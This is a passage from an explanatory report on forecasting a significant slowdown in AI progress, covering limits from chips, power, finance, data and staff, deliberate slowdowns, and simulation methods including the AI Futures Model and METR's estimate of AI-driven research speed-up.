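| Stays flat | 2.8 times | 37% |

If capability grows in proportion to compute, flat spending would not quite cause a significant slowdown in the first three years. It would cause one in the next three, when total compute would double only 42% as many times as expected.

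The 1.56-fold row corresponds to a limit described in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's leading AI chips, already uses about half of its most advanced production capacity for them. It can double that share once by displacing phone chips. After that, growth depends on new factories and on how many lithography machines the Dutch company ASML can build to equip them. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% more chip production a year from 2029. With chips also improving 30% a year, computing power would then grow 1.56-fold a year, and progress that used to take two years would take three to five.

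That is between 40% and 67% of the old pace, so the limit might or might not cause a significant slowdown. Trillions of dollars in AI revenue could also pay for much more factory capacity, since TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the last five years.

A war over Taiwan would be far more abrupt, because it would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. 80,000 Hours cites the forecasting site Metaculus for a 25% probability of an invasion before 2030. This is one of the few published probabilities for any of these limits, but it dates from February 2025.

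### How training can outgrow the total supply

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. That is twice the growth factor for new chips. Training can outgrow the total supply for as long as it takes a rising share of it, and the time left is

years = ln(highest possible share / current share) / ln(growth of training / growth of total)

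*AI in 2030* reports that a single frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it was running. It also reports that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold. If one run could use at most 25% of the total (an illustrative limit), training would reach that limit after three to four years, between late 2028 and late 2029. Training compute could then grow no faster than installed capacity. Measured in doublings per year, a drop from 4.5-fold to 2.3-fold growth would leave training compute growing at 55% of its earlier pace, slightly too fast to count as a significant slowdown.

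A company can also give the final training run a larger share of its own compute. Denain and Wu explain that this run comes after a long series of experiments, synthetic data generation and models that the company never releases. Moving compute from that work into the final run makes the next model larger but leaves less compute for finding better methods.

80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now accounts for most of it. The compute used for reinforcement learning can therefore no longer grow much faster than total training compute. Because reinforcement learning produced much of the improvement since 2024, progress could slow even if chip supply doesn't limit it.

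Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has also grown, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because developers would get a better result by starting later with better chips and methods. On the current trend, runs would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers used more chips at once to make up the difference.

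The leading companies are also taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. At those rates, a 20% share would grow to 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

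Newer figures bring that date forward. Worldwide capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the two companies still grow fourfold a year, their share of that capacity will rise from 20% to 80% in a little over three years, or by about mid-2029. Their share could stop growing sooner, because Google, Meta and SpaceX also want chips.

After that, the two companies could keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry did. Epoch AI calculates that spending on chips and data centers would then have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Two doublings would take it to about 12% of today's US economy. Epoch considers this possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. But it expects no sudden "wall" in 2029, because even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips,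 the chips would keep improving, and research could continue with what companies already have.

### Competition from users

Chips that are serving customers can't be used for research at the same time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's stock of the newest Nvidia chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (word fragments) per second with a large open model, depending on how much text the model had to read first. That capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year. Demand was growing about tenfold a year, though the evidence for this is indirect. At those rates, demand would catch up with even a fourfold surplus of capacity in about 15 months.

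Some AI companies had begun rationing compute by then. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes Anthropic tightening usage limits at peak hours and OpenAI shutting down its video generator, Sora, as use of OpenAI's coding assistant surged.

In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because agents depend heavily on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, which are the features that have improved most in newer chips. This growth was still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

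A compute shortage has opposing effects on the probability of a slowdown. It gives companies a reason to move chips from research to paying customers, which slows development of the next model. It also raises prices, which brings in money for more chips. The first effect is immediate, while new data centers take years to build.

### Power and construction time

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI projected that power demand would grow about 2.1-fold a year for frontier AI and about 1.6-fold for all AI. The largest data center Epoch AI lists, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts (GW). If the trend in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continued, the leading system of 2030 would need 9 GW.

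The latest official outlook implies much slower growth. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centers worldwide would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Enlit World puts their 2025 use at about 485 terawatt-hours. The IEA cites slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging as constraints. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support, and the agency expects some will never be built.

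AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the IEA's projected increase, or 44 GW of continuous power. If they drew 15 to 30 GW in 2025 (an assumed range), their power use would grow 1.2- to 1.3-fold a year. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025 while its compute roughly quadrupled, so each gigawatt delivered about a third more compute every year. If both rates held, compute would grow roughly 1.6- to 1.75-fold a year. It would then double 51–61% as often as it does at the present 2.5-fold pace, which is close to the threshold for a significant slowdown.

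The IEA's projection assumes governments' stated policies and could easily be too low, as official forecasts for solar power were. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies can afford two or three times the usual price, but they can't easily get electricity sooner by paying more.

Edelman and Ho, of Epoch AI, based their 2025 forecast mainly on construction time. They argue that investors will expand about tenfold at a time, checking what the new models earn before expanding again, because the returns are too uncertain to spend a thousand times more in one step. Each cycle takes longer than the last, because larger projects need new data centers, then power plants, then chip factories. Their best guess is that each tenfold expansion takes about a year longer than the one before.

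They estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, or around 2035 with longer lead times. A trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases from $15 billion, so the trillion-dollar project itself would take less than two years longer to build than a project would today. The rest of the five-year delay accumulates because each expansion has to wait for the one before.

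The estimate of one year per step is based on a handful of projects whose build times vary widely. SpaceX's first Colossus data center took 122 days, while Meta's much larger Hyperion was expected to take four to five years. In discussing their uncertainty, Edelman and Ho use eight months per step instead of a year and accept that it might be four months.

Spending has shown little sign of the delay so far. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, compared with 2.2-fold growth in Edelman and Ho's trend. This doesn't refute them, since the longest lead times apply to projects that companies have barely started.

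Epoch AI reports that computing capacity at the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But in *Largest AI Data Center*, Cottier (2026) expects no site much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when the largest site's capacity should return to its trend. Companies can work around this pause by training across several sites.

### Money

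Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that money will limit the growth of computing power for AI training. A training system planned for 2026 would have 160 times the computing power of the one that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which works out to 3.55-fold growth a year. Better chips account for only about 1.4-fold a year. Most of the rest comes from higher spending, with the cost of the largest systems rising about 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030.

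If spending levels off in 2028, compute will then grow only as fast as chips improve. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. They would double about 27% as often as before.

One commenter on the essay estimated compute growth from chip production instead of spending. The commenter expected factories to keep expanding and chips to keep improving, so compute would still grow about 1.56-fold a year. That is 35% of the old pace, which is faster than Nesov's estimate but still a significant slowdown in compute.

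Nesov's argument applies only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. That condition looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025. 80,000 Hours estimates that the leading AI companies have a combined revenue of about $100 billion a year, and that it grew 3-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. Even if it only tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion a year around 2030.

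Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) cites a securities filing showing that Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, to $17 billion, after rising 144% the quarter before. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. But Anthropic also made an operating loss and disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company can meet its commitments only if it keeps growing quickly for several years.

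OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Two months is too short to establish a trend, but if the pause continued, it would be the earliest sign of Nesov's scenario, because spending plans follow expected revenue.

Chip suppliers have seen no downturn. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

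The cloud companies that build most of the data centers have less room than before to increase their investment, which has been growing about 70% a year. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep expanding.

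Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing capacity for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the plan. Investors committed $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic leases over five years. The chip company Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. Five data center projects borrowed another $15.2 billion, and Google backed part of the rent.

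Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading companies, but an article in The Information about a panel on AI financing described capital as the main bottleneck. A gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a McKinsey forecast of 156 GW of demand by 2030 implies nearly $7 trillion in investment. The IEA's figure for the same period is $4 trillion. The two forecasts may cover different things, but a gap this large shows there is little agreement about how much investment will be needed.

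The case for Anthropic's debt is strong evidence for 2026 and 2027, when those chips arrive, but weaker evidence for 2029. The guarantors profit from the same expansion, so a fall in demand for AI would weaken them just when lenders needed their guarantees.

### Data and research staff

Training datasets grew about 2.7-fold a year in the period that *AI in 2030* covers, and high-quality human text is becoming scarce. Nesov expects the shortage to arrive sooner than older estimates suggested. Many current models are "sparse", meaning they use only a small part of the network for each token. This saves compute, but sparse models need several times more text to make the best use of the compute they have.

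Nesov estimates that a very sparse model trained with the compute available in 2026 would ideally use 400 trillion tokens. The largest public collection of web text held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, most of it low quality. Developers can repeat good text about five times with little loss and up to 15 times with some benefit, which nearly makes up the shortfall. A model trained in 2028 or 2029 on a $140 billion system would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, more than repetition can supply.

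A shortage of text matters less than it would have in 2024, because developers can have a model attempt thousands of problems, check the answers by computer, and train the next model on the successful attempts. In 2025, Nesov doubted that this training would create new abilities rather than bring out ones the model already had. Results from 2026 have mostly removed that doubt. 80,000 Hours describes AI solving hundreds of important mathematical problems in October, many of them open for decades.

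The method works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. METR's time horizon and the ECI rely heavily on such tasks, so a shortage of data is a weak reason to expect a slowdown in either. It is a stronger reason to expect one in work that takes judgment.

Research staff are harder to count. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year, though many of them do not do research. As discoveries get harder, more researchers are needed to keep algorithmic progress steady. 80,000 Hours assumes that the research workforce must double every one to three years and expects the supply of people to start running short in the early 2030s.

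AI may fill the gap before then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use had recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, and the figure measures use rather than results. Using agents as extra researchers also makes compute more important, because they run on the same chips as everything else.

80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in both compute and staff slows dramatically, progress that would have taken two years would take five to seven. That is 29–40% of the earlier pace, a significant slowdown even at the high end of the range.

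### Why the start date matters

Most of these limits seem likely to take effect in 2028 or later. 80,000 Hours expects every driver to keep growing until at least 2028 and calls 2028 to 2032 the decisive period. Progress in capabilities would slow later still. Another commenter on Nesov's essay guesses that if compute growth drops sharply by 2029, progress won't be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032, because companies take time to learn to use new compute.

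The limits on chips, money and text are all expected to bind almost too late to affect a three-year forecast made in December 2026. If progress continued at full speed through 2028 and then stopped completely, AI would still make two-thirds of the expected gain by December 2029. A supply limit could cause a significant slowdown in that period only if it arrived before mid-2028, for example because of a war over Taiwan or a financial crisis. A three-year forecast made in December 2028 would cover the years when these limits are expected to bind, so it should give a much higher probability of a significant slowdown.

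### Deliberate slowdowns

Companies or governments could slow AI progress before it reaches any of these limits, and some of the people running the leading companies now say they want to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

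The proposal's effect would depend on how companies measure their models' capabilities, and OpenAI suggested using perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Recent history supports his objection. Perplexity reflected little of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so a limit on it could have allowed most of that progress.

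So far these are proposals, and an agreement would need wide membership to affect the frontier. The ECI record now passes to a different company every few months, so a company that stopped alone would soon fall behind without slowing the field. If all the companies with closed models stopped, developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would catch up. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. For a significant slowdown over three years, everyone able to advance the frontier would have to stop for more than 18 months, or slow down by more than half for all three years.

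Governments can impose limits on companies that would not accept them voluntarily. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Next Web reported in August that the European Commission had been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market since August 2.

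These powers apply mainly to releases. A 19-day withdrawal barely affects a three-year forecast, and a company can keep training while it waits for permission. Longer holds would slow progress in publicly available models, but they would slow the underlying technology only if lost revenue led companies to invest less. A legal limit on training or data centers would slow the technology directly, but neither the American nor the European measure imposes one.

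Many forecasts leave this possibility out. 80,000 Hours gives a 40% probability to transformative AI within a few years, 30% to a slower path before 2036 and 30% to everything else, all "absent a major pause". *AI in 2030* extrapolates trends and names tight regulation as a reason they might fail. Nesov, Edelman and Ho, and Whitfill and colleagues model money, construction and compute without a political decision to stop. To get an overall probability, a forecaster has to add the missing case:

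P(slowdown) = p × s + (1 − p) × q

Here p is the chance of a deliberate slowdown, s is the chance that it is deep and long enough to meet the definition, and q is the probability from a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown. With invented values of 20% for p, 50% for s and 15% for q, the total probability is 22%. Almost half of that comes from the deliberate slowdown, so a forecaster who reported only q would leave out a large part of the risk.

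There is little evidence about the value of p. The companies calling for restraint have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to expansion, which suggests that p is low. But the US government has already forced a leading company to withdraw its best models, and a serious accident could change policy within weeks. A deliberate slowdown is also the only item in the table below that could start at any time.

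| Driver | Recent growth | Main limit | When it might bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips, by computing power | 2.5-fold a year | TSMC's factories and ASML's machines | From about 2029 |
| Compute of OpenAI and Anthropic | About fourfold a year | Their share of the world's chips | About 2029 to 2031 |
| Length of training runs | 1.4-fold a year | About nine months | 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029) |
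| Electricity for AI | 1.6-fold a year | Grid connections and equipment | Already binding in some regions |
| Largest data center | Doubles every seven months | Construction time | Pause until late 2027, longer delays in the 2030s |
| Cloud companies' investment | 1.7-fold a year | Cash flow, then lenders' confidence | Cash flow in late 2026, lenders perhaps 2028 to 2030 |
| Training data | 2.7-fold a year | Supply of human text | About 2028 |
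| Research staff | About 1.8-fold a year at OpenAI (all employees) | Number of skilled people | Early 2030s |
| Deliberate slowdown | Not applicable | Company agreements or government orders | Any time |

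## Scenario ensembles and simulation

The limits on chips, money, construction, text and staff could take effect in different years, and some would arrive together. To get one probability from these limits, a forecaster has to describe many possible futures and decide how likely each one is. Some published sets of scenarios only describe the futures, so they yield no probability. A scenario ensemble also weights each future, or draws futures at random, so the forecaster can calculate the share that contain a significant slowdown.

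### Scenarios without weights

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has described four paths for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on this work for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to the report's summary, progress could plausibly slow or level off because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The summary gives no probabilities for these outcomes.

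The table compares the four paths with the definition of a significant slowdown, using a three-year period and k = 0.5.

| Path | What it assumes | Significant slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | A bottleneck stops progress | Yes, if it starts within 18 months |
| Slow | A bottleneck reduces the pace | Only if the gain is less than half of the trend |
| Continue | Current rates hold | No |
| Accelerate | AI speeds up AI research | No |

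The OECD's "slow" path includes both progress at 90% of the old pace and progress at 20%, but only the second is a significant slowdown. Having four paths also doesn't justify giving each a 25% chance. If the OECD had split the slow path into a mild and a severe version, the same reasoning would give each path 20%, although nothing about AI had changed.

Scenarios without assigned probabilities can still be useful for planning. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using forecasts mainly to structure scenarios. They point out that defense planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. This works for contingency plans, but a lender to data centers needs an estimate of the risk to set an interest rate.

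Sarma and colleagues also object that decision-makers learn little from a bare "20% chance" about whether a particular action would change the odds. Simulation can help because a forecaster can change one assumption, such as the amount of public investment in chip factories, and rerun it to see how the probability changes.

### How a simulation produces a probability

The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, which has five steps:

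1. Choose the drivers and write down the equations that turn them into capability.
2. Give every driver and every uncertain parameter a distribution. Compute might grow between 1.5- and 5-fold a year, for example, and the elasticity of time horizon to compute might be between 0.3 and 0.6.
3. Specify which of these quantities tend to move together.
4. Draw one value for each of them, calculate capability year by year, and record the gain over the whole period.
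5. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of runs with a gain below k × b × H is the probability of a significant slowdown.

A 2023 model from Epoch AI follows this procedure, though Epoch used it to estimate when AI would become transformative, meaning as consequential as the industrial revolution. Each run sampled a growth rate for training spending, a pace of algorithmic progress and a rate of improvement from specialized hardware. Multiplying spending, computation per dollar and the algorithmic multiplier gave the effective compute available each year. Each run also sampled the effective compute that transformative AI would require. Effective compute had passed that requirement by 2030 in 57% of runs and by 2050 in 85%.

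This model represents slowdowns through ceilings on spending and algorithmic progress. The spending ceiling, which is the largest share of world output that anyone would spend on one training run, had an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46%, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the 2023 level of output. In each simulation, spending growth gradually slowed as spending approached the ceiling drawn for that simulation. Epoch could have used the same simulations to estimate the chance of a slowdown in effective compute by counting those in which effective compute doubled less than half as often as expected.

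Epoch AI took several of the simulation's distributions from a poll of its own staff and warned that the results were not its overall view. With 10,000 runs and a true probability of 31%, random sampling error is about half a percentage point. More runs would reduce that error but would not correct mistakes in the distributions or other assumptions.

### When drivers fail together

The third step is easy to skip because most software draws each quantity independently by default. Independent draws would be badly wrong for a funding shock. If investors lost confidence in AI, companies would order fewer chips, hire fewer researchers and cut compute for experiments, all within a year or so. In a simulation with independent draws, a very bad year for chips usually coincides with an ordinary year for staff and experiments, which partly offset the shortfall.

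As an invented example, suppose the gain in capability over three years is the sum of contributions from chips, staff and experiments. Each contributes 2 doublings on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the total is

3 × 0.6² × (1 + 2ρ)

The expected gain is always 6 doublings, and a significant slowdown means fewer than 3.

| Correlation between drivers | Standard deviation of total gain | Probability of a significant slowdown |
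|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 1.31 | 1.1% |
| 0.7 | 1.61 | 3% |
| 1 | 1.80 | 5% |

A slowdown is about 25 times as likely when the drivers are perfectly correlated as when they are independent, even if the forecast for each driver stays the same.

There are two common ways to build in the dependence. One is to give all the drivers a shared component:

zᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ

Here M is a random number common to all drivers in a run, eᵢ is a separate random number for driver i, and zᵢ is that driver's deviation from its trend, in standard deviations. Alternatively, the program can draw the shock itself, first drawing whether funding collapses and then drawing values for chips, staff and experiments from distributions that depend on the result.

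Drawing the shock explicitly is usually better, because people can argue about the chance of a funding collapse, but few have an opinion about whether ρ is 0.4 or 0.6. Correlated normal draws also understate how often extreme shortfalls coincide, and those are the cases that produce a slowdown. Past data offer little help with either method. AI investment has grown through nearly the whole period that the trends cover, so the data show how the drivers moved together during a boom but provide almost no evidence of how they would move in a bust.

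Dependence between drivers can also make a slowdown less likely. If progress needs every driver to keep pace, any one failure causes a slowdown, so the risk is lower when failures tend to happen together. In the earlier example of five drivers with a 90% chance each, a single shared cause for every failure would raise the chance that all of them keep pace from 59% to 90%. Some drivers may move in opposite directions. For example, a company that can't hire enough researchers may buy more compute and run AI agents instead.

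### A combined example

We can combine random variation around a trend with different scenarios for compute growth. All the numbers in this example are assumptions. If compute growth stays on trend, capability doubles 6 times in three years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.27 doublings. The threshold for a significant slowdown is 3 doublings over the same period. Compute growth has a 50% chance of staying on trend, a 35% chance of falling to half the trend rate and a 15% chance of falling to a quarter of it. Capability growth changes in proportion to compute growth, as in the basic model of Whitfill and colleagues.

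| Compute growth | Weight | Expected gain, in doublings | Chance of gaining fewer than 3 | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 50% | 6 | 0.9% | 0.5 points |
| Halves | 35% | 3 | 50% | 17.5 points |
| Falls to a quarter | 15% | 1.5 | 88% | 13.2 points |

The contributions add up to a slowdown probability of about 31%, compared with 0.9% from the trend alone. Almost all of the increase comes from the weights on slower compute growth, so a forecaster defending the 31% must justify those weights.

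The assumed link from compute to capability might also be wrong. Suppose there is a 40% chance that capability stays on its trend whatever happens to compute, perhaps because automated research makes up the difference. The probability of a slowdown is then 0.4 × 0.9% + 0.6 × 31%, or about 19%.

That calculation assumes the 40% doesn't depend on the path of compute, which is doubtful. Companies might cut spending because AI disappointed them, and in those futures capability is less likely to be on trend. If the chance of staying on trend is only 10% when compute growth slows, the slowdown probability is about 28%.

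Averaging the three futures before running the model causes a different error. Compute growth across them averages 71% of the trend pace, which implies an expected gain of 4.3 doublings. A forecaster who runs the model once on that average, with the same standard deviation, gets a slowdown probability of 16%, about half the correct figure. The forecaster has to run the model separately for each future and then average the resulting probabilities.

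The result is also sensitive to small changes in assumptions near the threshold. When compute growth halves, the expected gain is exactly at the threshold of 3 doublings. If continued hiring let capability grow at 55% of its old pace in that scenario instead of 50%, the scenario's chance of a slowdown would drop from 50% to 41%, and the total chance from 31% to 28%.

The starting date matters much more. The example assumes that compute growth changes on the first day of the forecast, but most of the supply limits seem likely to bind in 2028 or later. The table shows the calculation repeated with the same weights and later starting dates.

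| When compute growth slows | Capability follows compute | 40% chance that it stays on trend regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 31% | 19% |
| After one year | 15% | 10% |
| After two years | 4% | 3% |

For a three-year forecast made in December 2026, the last row represents a compute slowdown that begins in December 2028. A full simulation would draw the starting date at random along with everything else. It would also avoid the slight double counting in this example, since part of the 1.27 presumably comes from past ups and downs in compute.

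### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The 40% in the example represents how much AI already speeds up AI research, which simulators have had to estimate mostly by judgment. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside evidence on this so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined internal benchmark scores, records of training compute and the company's forecasts for its future models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

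Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The central estimate from benchmark scores alone is 1.9, but Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks.

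METR tentatively attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI, but only for October 2026. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. Employees told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and that fully autonomous work contributes little so far, though there are signs that this will soon change.

METR says its estimate may be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because Anthropic's capability index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. It says the estimate may also be too high because the index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, or because METR has underestimated causes unrelated to AI.

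Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling these questions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis. For now, anyone who uses the estimate in a simulation is relying on METR's judgment.

### The AI Futures Model and its revision

The best-known simulation of AI research speeding itself up is the AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In the model, AI takes over more of the research as effective compute grows, which changes the pace of further progress. Each run uses a different random draw of parameters, so the runs together give a distribution of dates for several milestones.

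The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI useful enough that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model used METR's time horizon to set how much effective compute this requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives two reasons for wanting alternatives. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about how sharply the time horizon should accelerate as effective compute grows, which can change the forecast enormously.

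Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double, then extrapolate until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. If uplift started at a hypothetical 1.5, three doublings would raise it to 2, then 3, then 5.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who developed the model, predicted slower growth in training compute and human research labor, and therefore slower progress before counting AI's effect on research. In a simulation of this kind, a slowdown depends largely on whether automation speeds up research before chips and new hires become scarce. If it does, progress may never drop below its trend. If scarcity comes first, AI improves more slowly, which also delays the automation that could have compensated.

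METR's report suggested that automation was well ahead. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. This is close to what a simple calculation gives. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate of 1.9, the rate due to AI alone would be 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72.

Less than three months earlier, their forecasts had made this look very unlikely. Even the most aggressive version, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

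Lifland and colleagues responded by filtering the simulated paths. They left the model and its parameter distributions unchanged and based the forecast only on the paths that matched the estimates of AI's speed-up. The same method can be applied to Epoch AI's 2023 model, in which a tenth of the runs reached transformative AI by 2025. Since that did not happen, removing those runs lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2030 from 57% to 52%.

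The main milestone in the revision is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. Among paths filtered for a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median date for reaching this milestone was February 2027. Adding a second filter, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, gave later dates, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in a typical path that passes the first filter alone.

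A filter this strict treats an uncertain measurement as exact. The same 80% share would put AI's contribution at 1.24 if Anthropic's total acceleration were 1.3, the low figure that would not surprise METR, and at 2.6 if the total were 3. A more careful method keeps every path and weights each one by how probable METR's evidence would be if that path were true.

The difference can be large when the surviving paths were unlikely to begin with. Suppose that 4% of paths are fast and 96% are slow, and that METR's evidence is eight times as likely on a fast path as on a slow one (an invented ratio). The fast paths should then get a weight of 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.96), or 25%, but the strict filter gives them 100%.

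The surviving paths may also match the evidence for the wrong reasons. When fewer than 4% of runs fit, either the world has followed an unusual path or the model has a flaw, and filtering the runs means assuming that the path was unusual. Lifland and colleagues looked for flaws in their parameters and equations but reached no firm conclusions. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They accept that the modeling may contain errors but doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

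They also used methods other than the filtered model. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing promising experiments, put the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's published figures on the automation of its research tasks gave late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. These forecasts agree fairly well, but they are another case of dependence because most of them use recent data from Anthropic. If the company's progress in 2026 was a temporary burst, several of them will be too early.

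All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. Mowshowitz thinks the revision is in the right direction but puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%.

None of these figures is the probability of a significant slowdown. Estimating that probability from the AI Futures Model would require counting the paths in which capability grows by less than half of what the trend predicts, then adding the chance of a deliberate slowdown. The filter probably lowers that count because it removes the paths in which AI contributes little to research, and those paths depend most on chips and hiring.

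The miss should also make a forecaster less confident in the model's slowdown forecasts, because a range that was too narrow on the fast side may well be too narrow on the slow side. A single miss proves little, though, since something with a 4% chance happens once in 25 times even if the model is right.

### A 49% result that is easy to misread

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) used simulation to test whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. This scenario is a software-only singularity with the number of researchers also held fixed. Research could keep accelerating in 49% of draws. The remaining 51% is not an estimate of the chance that AI slows down, because the simulation assumes that neither compute nor staff grows.

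Tadepalli's model separates improvements in AI's capability from improvements in its efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Many simpler models merge the two, which implies that enough first-year students could replace a leading AI researcher. If only efficiency improves in Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only humans can do remain the bottleneck, while improving only capability spreads the same compute over more tasks.

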